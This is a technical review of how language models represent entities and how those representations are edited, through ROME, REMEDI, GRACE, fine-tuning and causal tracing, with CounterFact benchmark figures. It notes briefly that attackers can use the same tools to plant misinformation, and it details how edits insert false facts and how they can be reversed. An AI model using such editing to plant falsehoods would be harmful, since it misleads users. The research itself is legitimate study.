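# Permanent representation editing in language models: changing how a model represents an entity so that its outputs change

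## What is an entity's representation, and what makes a change to it permanent?

A large language model stores what it has learned about an entity (any named person, place, organisation or thing) as numbers. Representation editing changes those numbers so that the model writes something different about that entity. The edit may be a correction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that still names Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and should name Friedrich Merz. The edit may also be a deliberate falsehood, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, which researchers favour as a test because the model is unlikely to have learned it in training. Outside the laboratory, people edit models to update facts or remove dangerous knowledge, and an attacker can use the same tools to plant misinformation.

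### One sentence, from text to prediction

Most current language models are transformers, which work on tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokeniser splits a sentence, such as the unfinished "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", into tokens and replaces each one with an id number from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token and names often get several. In an example from *SWEA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), "San Francisco" becomes the ids 2986 and 6033.

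Each id picks out one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, is the token's input embedding. It is the same in every sentence, so "Tower" has the same input embedding after "Eiffel" as after "Bell".

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a starting point for much of the later work on editing, describes the layers' processing as a grid in which every token has a vector, called its hidden state, at every layer. Each layer adds two contributions to this vector.

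new hidden state = previous hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Tower" can depend on "Eiffel", but not the reverse. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's state by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Meng and colleagues interpret this as a memory in which the first matrix turns the state into a key and the second returns the value for that key. In this interpretation, when the layer receives a state that represents the Eiffel Tower, it outputs properties of the Eiffel Tower, including its location.

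GPT-2 XL, the model they used for most of their work, repeats this through 48 layers. It then predicts the next token from the hidden state of the final token alone, here "of". The unembedding matrix turns that state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities, with "Paris" the highest if the model is right.

A language model represents the Eiffel Tower with many vectors. It stores an input embedding for each token of the name, and other names that contain those tokens share the same embeddings. It also computes dozens of hidden states afresh on every run, and these change with the preceding text. To get one vector for a subject, Meng and colleagues averaged over short random texts that all ended in the name, and their edits were slightly worse when they skipped this step. Which hidden states matter most for facts is an empirical question. Meng and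 colleagues concluded that they were the ones in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.

Some models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, which is called tying the embeddings. Press and Wolf (2016) recommended this in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. Tying saves a lot of space in small models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that the embedding matrices make up over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. GPT-2 and Gemma use tied embeddings, as do Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 keep two separate matrices. In the Qwen3 family, models up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings, and those from 8 billion have separate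 ones.

The effect of editing a row depends on whether the model is tied. In a tied model, changing the row for "Tower" alters both how the model processes the token as input and how likely it is to output it. The shared row also tends to resemble an output row more than an input row. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the model OLMo-1B. After the best linear fit between the matrices, the tied rows had an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.72 with the untied output matrix and 0.53 with the untied input matrix. The two versions had trained on somewhat different data, so the comparison is imperfect, but a second pair of models showed the same pattern.

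### Run-time shifts and stored edits

The quickest way to change what a model writes about an entity is to change a hidden state while the model runs. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) gives the basic recipe as h + αw, where h is the hidden state, w is the vector added to it, and α is the strength of the addition. This run-time shift, which much of the literature calls steering, leaves the weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, illustrate it with the sentence "John went to work at". They change the hidden state of "John", at one token and one layer, to encode the attribute "plays the oboe", with the aim of making "the concert hall" a more likely continuation.

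Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, see an advantage in steering because an operator can switch it on or off, or adjust it for each request. But this also means somebody has to supply the vector every time, and anyone who copies only the model's weights gets the original representation of John.

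A permanent edit is stored in the model's weights, or in a table distributed with them, and it takes effect on every run without further instruction.

Run-time steering and stored edits are mathematically close. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that a linear step inside a transformer computes Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix, h is the incoming hidden state and b is a constant vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector after that step gives exactly the same result as adding it to b, so saving the new b turns the run-time shift into a stored edit. But the bias acts on every token of every text, so a vector that pushes the Eiffel Tower towards Rome also pushes the Louvre there. A change to W is more promising for editing a single entity, because its effect (ΔW times h) depends on the hidden state.

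The most familiar way to change W is fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on new examples. It can adjust all the weights or a chosen few. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W and is added to it. For a square matrix 4,096 numbers wide, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of roughly 16.8 million. The developer can then merge the product into W or keep it as a separate small file. Fine-tuning is one way to make an edit, and developers also routinely fine-tune models that somebody else has already edited.

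### Three meanings of "permanent"

Researchers do not agree on a word for an edit that lasts. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), which is about removing knowledge, calls a change "persistent" if it modifies the weights and "robust" if it withstands deliberate attempts at recovery. These terms are useful, but they do not quite cover whether a change survives ordinary later training, such as when a company fine-tunes the model for customer service. It seems better to separate three properties.

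The weakest form of permanence requires only that the change need no instruction at run time. By definition, every stored edit has this property and no run-time shift does. This includes an edit stored in a table, although it would not meet the weight-based definition of Suslik and colleagues.

A stronger requirement is that the edit be durable, meaning that it survives later training. If a developer edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and a customer then fine-tunes the model on unrelated material, the edit may not survive. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that edits generally decay under fine-tuning. Wen (2025) found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that edits fade more easily than facts from the original training.

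In the remaining sense, a change is permanent if nobody can easily undo it. How easy that is depends largely on who is trying. An owner with a backup can restore the old file, and an edit stored in a separate table can be removed by deleting its entry. Undoing the change is harder for someone who has only the edited weights and doesn't know which fact changed.

Even that person has a decent chance of recovering the original answer, at least after the simplest edits. Youssef and colleagues studied edits by ROME, Meng and colleagues' method, which adds a rank-one matrix (the product of one column and one row) to an MLP weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, with a similarity of 0.98. Youssef and colleagues therefore tried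 to undo the edits by deleting the largest pieces. Across 310 test edits, each in its own copy of the model, the best setting restored the original answer in about 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% for Qwen2.5.

In Llama 3, the similarity between the edit and the largest piece was only 0.20, and the edit seems to spread over several pieces, which is consistent with the drop in the newer models. Removing an edit was also easier than recovering what it had replaced. In Llama 3, the planted answer survived in about 6% of cases, while the original failed to return in 20%. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) extends the idea to locating and reversing chosen edits in models with 100 edits.

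The corresponding test for erased knowledge is relearning. Suslik and colleagues train the model on a few paragraphs about the removed subject and measure how much of the erased knowledge returns.

### How a stored edit finds its entity

An edit to a model's representation of the Eiffel Tower should take effect only when the text is about the Eiffel Tower. The model therefore needs a way to recognise when the edit applies, and existing methods do this in three ways.

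One is token identity. The edit changes a row of the embedding matrix, and the change applies wherever that token appears. Suslik and colleagues do this by subtracting the part of a token's embedding that relates to an unwanted concept, altering at most 0.14% of the vocabulary per concept. Recognition is automatic and exact, but it ignores context. This does little harm when a token belongs to one subject, but a good deal with a shared token such as "Tower", because the edit also affects the Tower of London.

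Matching the whole name is more selective. Li and colleagues keep their edits in a table whose keys are sequences of token ids; San Francisco's key is "2986_6033". When the sequence appears in a text, the system adds the stored vectors to the input embeddings of those tokens, without changing the embedding matrix. "San" alone does not trigger the edit, but neither does an alias unless someone has listed it. Name matching also can't distinguish between entities with the same name, such as London Bridge and the second London Bridge that Hernandez and colleagues mention, in Lake Havasu City, Arizona.

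The third approach compares hidden states. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a codebook to one layer. Each entry holds a key (a hidden state saved when the edit was made), a value, and a radius. On a new input, the system measures the distance from the current hidden state to the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than the radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer runs as before. ROME does something similar inside the weight matrix, but without a sharp cut-off. The more an incoming state resembles the stored key, the more strongly it retrieves the new value. Since hidden states reflect meaning as well as spelling, comparing them can catch rephrasings that a name match would miss. Li and colleagues object that it also confuses entities whose vectors lie close together. GRACE makes this trade-off explicit in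 the radius, since a larger one catches more paraphrases but also more unrelated inputs.

### Scoring an edit

To compare editing methods, researchers break facts into three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Three measures recur throughout the literature. Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt used to make the edit, generalisation is whether it works on paraphrases of that prompt, and specificity is whether other facts stay the same.

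Meng and colleagues built the test set CounterFact around these measures. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact for the editor to insert, such as that Gazi University is headquartered in Glasgow instead of Ankara.

| Measure | Example prompt | Counts as a success if |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" | Glasgow is likelier than Ankara |
| Generalisation | "Gazi University is headquartered in" | Glasgow is likelier than Ankara |
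| Specificity | "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in" | Ankara is likelier than Glasgow |

The specificity prompts use neighbours, entities that share the subject's original object, because their vectors tend to lie near the subject's and damage is most likely to show there. For the Eiffel Tower, these might be the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. All three measures are needed because an edit can score well on two and fail the third. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on each false fact, efficacy was 100% and generalisation 97%, but specificity fell to 10%. The unedited model scored 83% on specificity, so an editor should be compared with that figure, not 100%.

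The older test set, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with true answers, such as "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" (1958). Each record also includes a rephrased question and an unrelated one. The unrelated question is a weak test of specificity because an edit rarely affects a random fact. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, every editor scored between 23% and 25% on it, about the same as the unedited GPT-2 XL. But zsRE is the stricter test of efficacy, because it requires the new object to be the model's top prediction, while CounterFact requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one. A model can therefore score 100% for efficacy on CounterFact and still, when generating text freely, place Gazi University in a third city that is neither the old one nor the new one.

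## Where in the model is an entity represented?

Llama-2's tokeniser splits "Eiffel Tower" into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", and none of the four input embeddings represents the landmark. The model has to combine the tokens and then retrieve what it learned about the landmark in training. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly by changing a hidden state and measuring the effect on the output. They largely agree that the combined representation forms at the last token of the name, starting in the early layers, but they disagree about whether evidence from these experiments helps in choosing where to edit.

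### How the pieces of a name become one entity

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the joining step in Llama2-7B. They took 8,933 English words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole and split them, for example "table" into "ta" and "ble", so that they could compare each split word with the intact one. If the model joins the pieces, the hidden state at "ble" should end up close to the state for "table". They measured this closeness at layer 30 of 32.

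The model handles some splits of a word much better than others. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts much the same next words as for the whole word, such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word.

To find the components responsible, Busigin and Pinter paired words that share one piece. The model joins "po" and "or" into "poor" successfully, but largely fails with "err" and "or". They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed run, at the position of "or", and measured how far the final state moved towards "poor". This technique is called activation patching. Both words end in the same piece, so the difference has to come from the first piece, and only attention can carry information from one token to another.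 Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component. (They count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.)

The result reversed for words that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food". Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore seems to bring information about the first piece to the last one, where the MLP combines the two. This step matters less for ordinary phrases. Swapping the attention output between "the cat" and "a cat" closed about 6% of the gap, against 51% for split words on a comparable measure.

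Words split into more pieces take more layers. Two-piece words closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. The same two stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, but the depth varied with how the model encodes position. Models that use rotary encoding (RoPE), which makes relative position directly available to attention, took 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10. Busigin and Pinter suspect that attention can pick out the preceding token in one step when it has relative positions, but they did not test this.

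For entity editing, the main weakness of this study is that it excludes most entities, because a name that is always split into several tokens has no single-token version to compare with. The evidence on real names is less direct. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined the first attention layer of GPT-2 from its weights alone and found that it favours nearby tokens and tokens that belong with the current one. For "Jackson", the preceding token that one attention head scored highest was "Peter", followed by "Jesse" and "Michael". So GPT-2 can start joining the parts of a name in its first layer, although the weights don't show how well it does this.

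Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. These simple classifiers predict from a hidden state which token it belongs to and which tokens came before. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. For example, they soon could not identify either word in "Star Wars" from the state at "Wars". Other tokens showed no such drop. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model replaces the tokens with a representation of the whole entity. They saw the same pattern in words split into several tokens, such as "northeastern", which is some reason to think that Busigin and Pinter's mechanism extends to names. But a failed linear probe shows only that the tokens are no longer readable in the old form, and the information may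 still be present in another form.

A model can also start to recognize an entity before the last token of its name. Feucht and colleagues note that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

### Causal tracing

The model forms a representation of an entity by joining its tokens, but an editor usually wants to change a fact about the entity. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which compares three runs on the same prompt to find which hidden states matter when the model recalls a fact.

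1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves every hidden state.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the input embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Space Needle", and runs the model again. The model loses track of the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The researcher adds the same noise, but at one token and one layer replaces the hidden state with the clean one from the first run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

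The effect of that hidden state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps which states can restore the answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 for a similar prompt about the Space Needle.

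Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. The map also showed strong effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from there. The new finding was the effect at the subject's last token, which makes sense because the model has not seen the whole name until then, and after "Space" alone the text might still be about *Space Jam*.

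Two further results pointed to the MLP layers. When Meng and colleagues restored only MLP outputs at the last subject token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They then restored a hidden state while keeping the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted condition. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. A clean early state therefore seems to help only because the middle MLP layers process it. Meng and colleagues took this as support for their view that MLP layers act as a memory, and proposed that attention later copies the retrieved information to the end of the prompt.

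The map is coarser than it may look. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that its version of the test restores ten layers at once, so that test cannot identify a single layer where a fact is stored.

### What gathers at the last token

Causal tracing identifies which hidden states are important, but not what they contain. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tried to read their contents. They converted hidden states from the middle of the network into token scores, as if they were final states, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".

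One measure was the share of the 50 tokens that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the other positions checked. For the average of the name's input embeddings, it was only about 4% in GPT-2 XL. Most of what the model can express about an entity therefore comes from the layers, so the entity's embedding rows are a poor place to look for facts about it.

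Geva and colleagues next switched off either the MLP or attention at the last subject token, across ten consecutive layers at a time. The share of related tokens fell by about 88% without the early MLP layers, but by less than 30% without attention. This supports Meng and colleagues on the importance of MLP layers, but places some of the storage in layers before the middle of the network.

A subject has many attributes, and the model has to select the one that completes the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the correct answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens in the subject's hidden state just before the model extracted the answer. The model selects the answer mostly through attention. In 68% of prompts, the attention output at the last token of the prompt had the model's eventual answer as its top token in at least one layer, compared with 31% for MLP outputs. When Geva and colleagues stopped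 the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to that answer. So part of a fact may be stored outside the MLP layers, where an MLP edit would not change it. Converting an intermediate state into token scores is only an approximation and works worst in early layers, so some of the rise to 50% may come from the measurement, though Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it.

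### The last token or the whole name?

All this work reads the entity from the last token of its name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether another choice would be better. They took names from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of sentences with labelled entities, in which 87% of the test names have at least two tokens. They extracted a hidden state from each name and fed it back into the same model in place of an input embedding, together with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. They did not change the model's weights, and they counted an output as correct only if it matched the name exactly.

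The model Phi-2 reproduced 64% of names from the last token's state at its best layer. This rose to 93% when the model could also see the original sentence, because it could then copy the name. As a control, Morand and colleagues tried random three-token sequences, and Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of them without the sentence. The model evidently handles names differently from arbitrary strings. It did best with names that are common in training text, and a name's frequency mattered more than its number of tokens.

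Averaging the states of all the name's tokens gave better results than using the last token alone. At the embedding layer, the model reproduced 51% of names from the average and 33% from the last token. Averaging was almost certain to win there, because the last token's input embedding contains nothing about the tokens before it, but it also did better overall in the later layers. Averaging doesn't preserve token order, and the model sometimes turned the averaged embeddings of "ITALY" into "YALIT". The model reproduced 64% of names from the last token's state in the middle layers, which is more than it did from the averaged embeddings, so the layers must add something that a mixture of tokens lacks.

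However, Morand and colleagues also tested for knowledge about the entity by fitting a linear map from a landmark's representation to that of its country, using 50 examples. With last-token states, the map led to the right country in 74% of test cases. It did worse with averaged states, and the results for other relations were similar. Averaging seems to preserve more of the name's spelling but less knowledge about the entity. The last token therefore still looks like the better target for changing a fact about an entity, such as the city where the model places the Eiffel Tower.

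In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used a test that does not require the model to spell anything. They checked whether the model's states for mentions of one entity lie close together and apart from those for other entities. They ran about 160,000 sentences covering 7,877 entities through five models, took the state at the last token of each mention, and reduced it to 20 dimensions. They then assigned each mention to the entity whose average state was nearest. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and random vectors score about 0.01.

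The models did well on names shared by several entities, scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 at their best layers. In the embedding layer of Llama-2 7B, the representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed. By layer 8 they had separated, and the model's score on shared names had risen from 0.38 to 0.87. The models did less well on entities with several different names, with best scores from 0.66 to about 0.8. On these, Llama-2 7B's score peaked around layers 6 to 8 and then declined, perhaps because the later layers shift to predicting the next word.

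Averaging made almost no difference to these trends, except at the embedding layer, where it helped with entities that have several names. Sakata and colleagues attribute this to the extra spelling information. This fits Morand and colleagues' results quite well. However, Sakata and colleagues fed each sentence to the model twice and took the state from the second copy, so that it could reflect words after the name. A model given the sentence only once probably separates entities less cleanly.

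They also had Llama-2 7B complete prompts such as "[X] was founded in" under different names for the same organisation. When the names were similar, an average of 71% of its answers agreed with the most common one, compared with 39% when the names were very different. If the model does not connect two names, an edit made under one may well not change its answers under the other.

### Does finding a fact help to edit it?

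Meng and colleagues treated successful editing as confirmation of their tracing results. They applied their editing method, ROME, at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalisation peaked at layer 18, near layer 15, where tracing had found the hidden state with the strongest effect.

Hase and colleagues object that this agreement holds only between averages. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it should also help researchers choose which layer to edit to change that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that for many of them the tracing effect peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its multi-layer successor MEMIT edit. Some of these peaks were at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at nine layers and compared how well each edit worked with the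 tracing effect at the same layer.

Tracing results and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

These figures overstate the case somewhat. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the objection still holds in harder conditions. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, two forms of fine-tuning, and tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added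 at most 3.2 percentage points. Scoring edits on paraphrases and neighbouring entities did not change the conclusion.

Meng and colleagues' own hypothesis could explain why edits can succeed in layers other than those where tracing locates a fact. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, so a fact's current location would not restrict where an editor can write a new one. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that, because the layers' contributions add up, a strong edit in one layer can override the contributions of several others. Geva and colleagues cite the mismatch between tracing and editing as a motivation for their study, and their finding that attributes build up over many layers fits this explanation. It is harder to explain why ROME still worked at layer 25 of GPT-J's 28, since attention has presumably read most of what it needs from the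 subject by then.

Researchers disagree about whether transformer layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite research in which changing the order of the layers made little difference. Hase and colleagues cite research in which arbitrary swaps did great damage, but they do not settle the question.

They credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLP layers and the last subject token, where ROME performs better on average than at other tokens. They object to using it to choose which layer to edit. Tracing predicted editing success best when they made the editing task resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, always choosing the same early-to-middle MLP layer would have worked better than choosing a layer by tracing.

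## Does shifting an entity's hidden state change what the model writes?

Causal tracing restores hidden states that the model has already computed, so it can't show what happens when somebody adds a vector for a property the entity never had. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with REMEDI, the method behind the example of John and the oboe. They found that shifting one hidden state can change a model's free text about an entity as well as its short answers. It is less clear whether this changes how the model represents the entity or only makes certain words more likely.

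### How REMEDI builds a shift

REMEDI changes the hidden state at the last token of the entity's name, in one layer:

z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

Here h_entity is the state the model has computed for the entity, h_attr is a vector for the attribute, and z is the state that replaces h_entity. To get h_attr, Hernandez and colleagues run the same model on a phrase such as "plays the oboe" and average the hidden states of its tokens. The matrix W and the vector b, which are part of the editor and not the language model, turn that average into a shift that has the right effect when added to h_entity. For each task, Hernandez and colleagues train one W and one b on 5,000 examples, then apply them to new combinations of entity and attribute.

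### Detecting an attribute and causing it

An obvious way to train W and b would be as a probe that predicts whether an entity has an attribute:

p(attribute | entity) = σ(h_entityᵀ W h_attr + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and b is a single number here. If the probe works, W h_attr points in a direction that distinguishes oboists from other people. But a probe will use any difference between the two groups, including differences that the later layers ignore. If the direction reflects only those ignored differences, adding it to John's state would change the probe's output but not the text. Hernandez and colleagues rejected editing the state this way for that reason.

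In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, about real and invented entities, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A linear probe separated the two kinds perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But when they added the average difference between the two groups' hidden states, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

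Galeone and colleagues had more success with a vector built partly from the unembedding rows of refusal words such as "cannot". It raised refusals from 13% to 60% on plausible-sounding invented facts, and the model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 real questions. They also report an angle of about 83° between a detection direction and the refusal direction, but this is weak evidence because unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and they found that the angle does not predict which behaviours a vector can steer. Some detection directions do affect refusals. In a test on 20 invented entities, one built from output words raised refusals from 60% to 85%.

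The effect of shifting a hidden state depends on where the shift is made as well as its direction. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes that detect whether an object has been removed from a box, one at the object's token and one at the box's. Erasing the signal at the object's token changed what the model wrote about the object, but erasing it at the box's token did not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting information and changing behaviour, using a probe for true statements. The features that best matched the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour only about a third as often as features chosen partly by their activity.

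A detector can still be a useful starting point for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that removing the directions that predict a concept without causing it improved median steering by 29% and reduced concept detection accuracy by only 3%.

### Training on what the model writes

REMEDI avoids the problem by training W and b on the model's output. Each example contains a text that mentions an entity, an attribute, and a target word that should follow if the entity has that attribute. The quantity to minimise has three terms:

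L = L_tgt + λ₁ L_prior + λ₂ L_KL

The first term, L_tgt, is the negative log probability of the target word after the shift. It is low only if the shift makes the model more likely to write that word, so a direction that merely correlates with the attribute gives a high L_tgt.

L_prior is the log probability of the old answer, and minimising it makes that answer less likely. Without this term, a strong association such as London Bridge with London could still outweigh the new fact. Hernandez and colleagues set λ₁ to zero for people the model has no information about, since there is no old answer to suppress.

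The third term, L_KL, prevents the shift from making the model write the target word everywhere. It penalises any difference between the model's predictions with and without the shift at the tokens between the entity's name and the answer. In the experiment on famous entities, it had ten times the weight of the other two terms.

### Giving a stranger an occupation

The first experiment used short biographies from the web that identified each person only by first name. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J one sentence from a biography, followed by a prompt such as "Anita has the occupation of", and checked which of 28 occupations it ranked highest. GPT-J often failed to use the biography. For example, it described Anita as a nurse after being given a sentence about her legal office serving part of the Eastern Shore.

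REMEDI computed h_attr from the same sentence, so it had no extra information. It added the shift at layer 12. Fluency here measures the variety of word pairs and triples, which falls when text becomes repetitive.

| Prompt | Accuracy without shift | Accuracy with shift | Fluency without shift | Fluency with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biography | 55% | 71% | 593.3 | 593.2 |
| Without biography | 5% | 66% | 662.2 | 656.9 |

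The second row is more informative because the prompt contains nothing about Anita except her name, and random guessing would be right only about 4% of the time. The biography can influence the answer only through the vector at "Anita", so that vector must causally affect the text that follows.

The gain in the first row seems to depend on the model. With the biography in the prompt, the shift raised accuracy only from 7.9% to 8.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 71% to 72% in Llama-2-13b. Without the biography, it raised accuracy from 1% to 27% in GPT-2 XL and from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-13b. REMEDI can therefore substitute for a biography in all three models, but when the prompt already contains one, it clearly helps only in GPT-J.

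Like any run-time shift, this one leaves the weights unchanged, so on the next run Anita is a stranger again.

### Overwriting what the model already knows

Famous entities are harder to edit because the shift has to override facts the model learned in training. Hernandez and colleagues tested GPT-J on 5,000 CounterFact records and compared REMEDI with ROME, fine-tuning, and stating the new fact at the start of the prompt. They also scored the generated text on two measures. Consistency is the text's similarity to Wikipedia articles about entities that really have the new attribute. Essence is how similar the model's description of the entity is to the one it gave before the edit.

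| Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |

REMEDI was much more reliable than prompting at getting the new fact into the output. It was nearly as effective as ROME, though the free text generated after ROME edits fitted the new fact better. REMEDI's specificity is perfect by design, because the shift is added only when the text is about the edited entity. Hernandez and colleagues write that ROME changes related facts about 21% of the time, but that figure probably overstates the damage, since even the unedited GPT-J falls well short of 100% on this measure.

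REMEDI's drawback is the loss in the essence column. Some loss is reasonable, since one fact implies others. For example, when the shift made Leonhard Euler's field opera, GPT-J also wrote that he was born in Venice. Other changes are plainly failures. After a shift meant to make Japan the origin of Wiener schnitzel, the model described it as a Japanese anime series. After a shift that moved the comedy *My Name Is Earl* to another network, it dated the programme to the 1970s. After REMEDI turned a footballer into a quarterback, the model wrote that his greatest strength was "quarterback quarterback quarterback quarterback".

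W and b generalised to attributes absent from their training data. Efficacy was 95.5% for those attributes and 99.5% for attributes in the data.

Shifting the hidden state at early layers worked best for famous entities, and Hernandez and colleagues used layer 1. For the unfamiliar people in the biographies, early and middle layers worked about equally well. This is probably because a shift at a later layer has to outweigh what the earlier layers have added about the entity, and they add very little about someone the model doesn't know.

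A researcher can also derive a shift from the model's own computation, without training an editor on thousands of examples. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate the step from a subject's hidden state s to the final state o, from which the model predicts the object, as o ≈ Ws + b. They estimate this W from eight examples of a relation by measuring how small changes in s alter o. Reversing the calculation gives the shift that should produce a different object:

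Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers take the object representation o′ from a run about the guitarist Cat Stevens, use it to compute a shift Δs, and add that shift to the hidden state for Miles Davis. They report that such edits can control the model's output. But the linear approximation behind the method reproduced the model's own answers more than 60% of the time for only about half of the 47 relations they studied. It did badly on others, such as the CEO of a company, so the method will not work reliably for every kind of fact.

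### A change of meaning, or only of the balance of answers?

REMEDI's training rewards a single target word, so a shift could succeed by making "attorney" more likely after Anita's name without changing anything else the model would write about her.

An experiment with common nouns suggests that adding a feature to a concept with REMEDI also affects related features. Hernandez and colleagues added features to concepts, for example making an olive out of metal, and measured the probability of other features that tend to go with the new one, such as being shiny. The average probability of these related features rose by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 when the prompt stated the new feature. Unrelated features rose by 0.2 points. The correlation between the model's probabilities for the related features and human judgements also increased, from 0.11 to 0.29.

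But the shift does not always preserve the relation between the entity and the new attribute. In one failure, the edit was meant to add the fact that London's twin city is Munich, but the model wrote "London is a city in Munich, Germany", which links the two cities without the twinning.

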